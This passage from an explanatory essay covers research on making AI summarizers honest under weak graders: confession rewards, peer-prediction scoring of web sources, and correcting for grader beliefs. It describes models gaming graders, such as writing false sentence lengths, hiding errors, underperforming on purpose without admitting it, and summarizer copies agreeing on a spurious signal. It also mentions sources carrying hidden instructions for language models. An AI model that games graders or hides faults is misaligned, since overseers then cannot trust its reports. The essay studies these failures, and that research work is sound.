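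*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the second reward might be harder to exploit than the first. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose a false confession would also fool its grader 50% of the time. An honest confession still has a higher expected reward than a false one if the grader accepts it more than 50% of the time, which should be easy because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

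OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. In another experiment, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths. The researchers deliberately used a weak grader, which was bad at counting, for both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to write the required length after each sentence, whether or not the sentence was that long. The grader detected fewer and fewer violations in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all the violations.

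It is less clear how much of the improvement is honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training in cases where the model had behaved badly. The main change was that the trained model more often stated clearly that it had failed, instead of saying it was unsure. This may be greater thoroughness rather than a shift from lying to telling the truth. Results seemed to get worse on one test that gave the model a reason to underperform. The model admitted to wrong answers but often did not say it had given them on purpose.

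For the test log, the summarizer might confess that its summary left out a failed restore and give the line number. A grader with the log could verify this in seconds, which would make informed grading much faster. If the summarizer claimed that it had left nothing out, the grader would still have to search the whole log. A grader without the log could verify neither statement. The summarizer also can't confess to missing a fault it didn't detect, and OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from this kind of genuine confusion.

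Confessions don't correct the reward for the summary, so the reader benefits only by seeing the confession. If the company lowered the summary's score whenever the model confessed to a fault, it would remove the separation between the two rewards that makes confessing worthwhile. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about what a confession covers and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

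### Scoring sources by agreement

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a system that rewards websites for accurate pages by including those pages in search summaries. The system does not train the summarizer, but it is relevant here because it uses peer prediction, a method from economics, to score honesty without anyone knowing the right answers.

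To score a page, the system drafts a summary from other pages and splits it into claims. A language model then labels each page as supporting or contradicting each claim. The page's score is how often its label matches other pages' labels on the same claim, minus how often its label on one claim matches their labels on different claims. The subtraction stops a page from scoring well just by having the same label on every claim.

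Suppose two honest summarizers read every test log, and 30% of nights have a fault. Their reports on the same night always match. Their reports on two different nights match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so each summarizer scores 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. Two summarizers that always write "no problems" match every time in both comparisons, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0.

In the paper's experiments, each question had seven sources, including one with plausible false information and one with hidden instructions for language models. Filtering out low-scoring sources raised the share of correct answers from 25.1% to 72.3% on questions from Google searches, and from 15.6% to 77.1% on a second set designed around conflicting evidence. Keeping only the claims that a majority of sources supported gave about 38% correct answers on both sets. The filtering method cost about $0.07 per question.

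The guarantees assume that, given whether a claim is true, each source's mistakes are independent of the others'. Separately written web pages may come close to meeting this assumption, but pages that copy one another do not, and copies of one summarizer probably wouldn't either. If two copies learned to report a fault whenever the log was unusually long, they would always agree about the same night. They could then score as well as honest summarizers, because peer prediction rewards them for responding to the same information, even if that information doesn't show whether a fault occurred.

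### Correcting for what the grader believes

The last remedy, which Lang and colleagues tested, keeps the uninformed graders but accounts for what they believe. The learning system looks for values that would explain the graders' choices given those beliefs, then trains the policy on those values.

This correction reached the best policy in three of the four toy cases. The corrected system installed only the driver when CUDA would probably fail, and it installed NumPy quietly whether or not the grader took a lack of output to mean success. The correction failed in the case where the agent hid its errors. Of the four, that case is the most like a false report of "no problems".

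The researchers gave the system the simulated grader's exact beliefs and probabilities of choosing each option. A company would have to estimate both, and beliefs differ between reviewers. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that knowing the beliefs perfectly would be enough to determine those values. If it would not be enough, some of the values that fit the grader's choices can produce a policy worse than the one ordinary RLHF produces.

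In the test-log example, a few informed grades could show how much the reviewer values true and false reassurances. The reviewer believed that 10% of reassurances were false and valued "no problems" at 0.7, which fits many pairs of values for true and false reassurances. Suppose the company showed the reviewer some false reassurances beside their logs, and the reviewer valued each at −2. The company could then solve 0.9v + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 and find that the reviewer values a true reassurance at v = 1. The reward model would still need the log to apply the right value on a given night.
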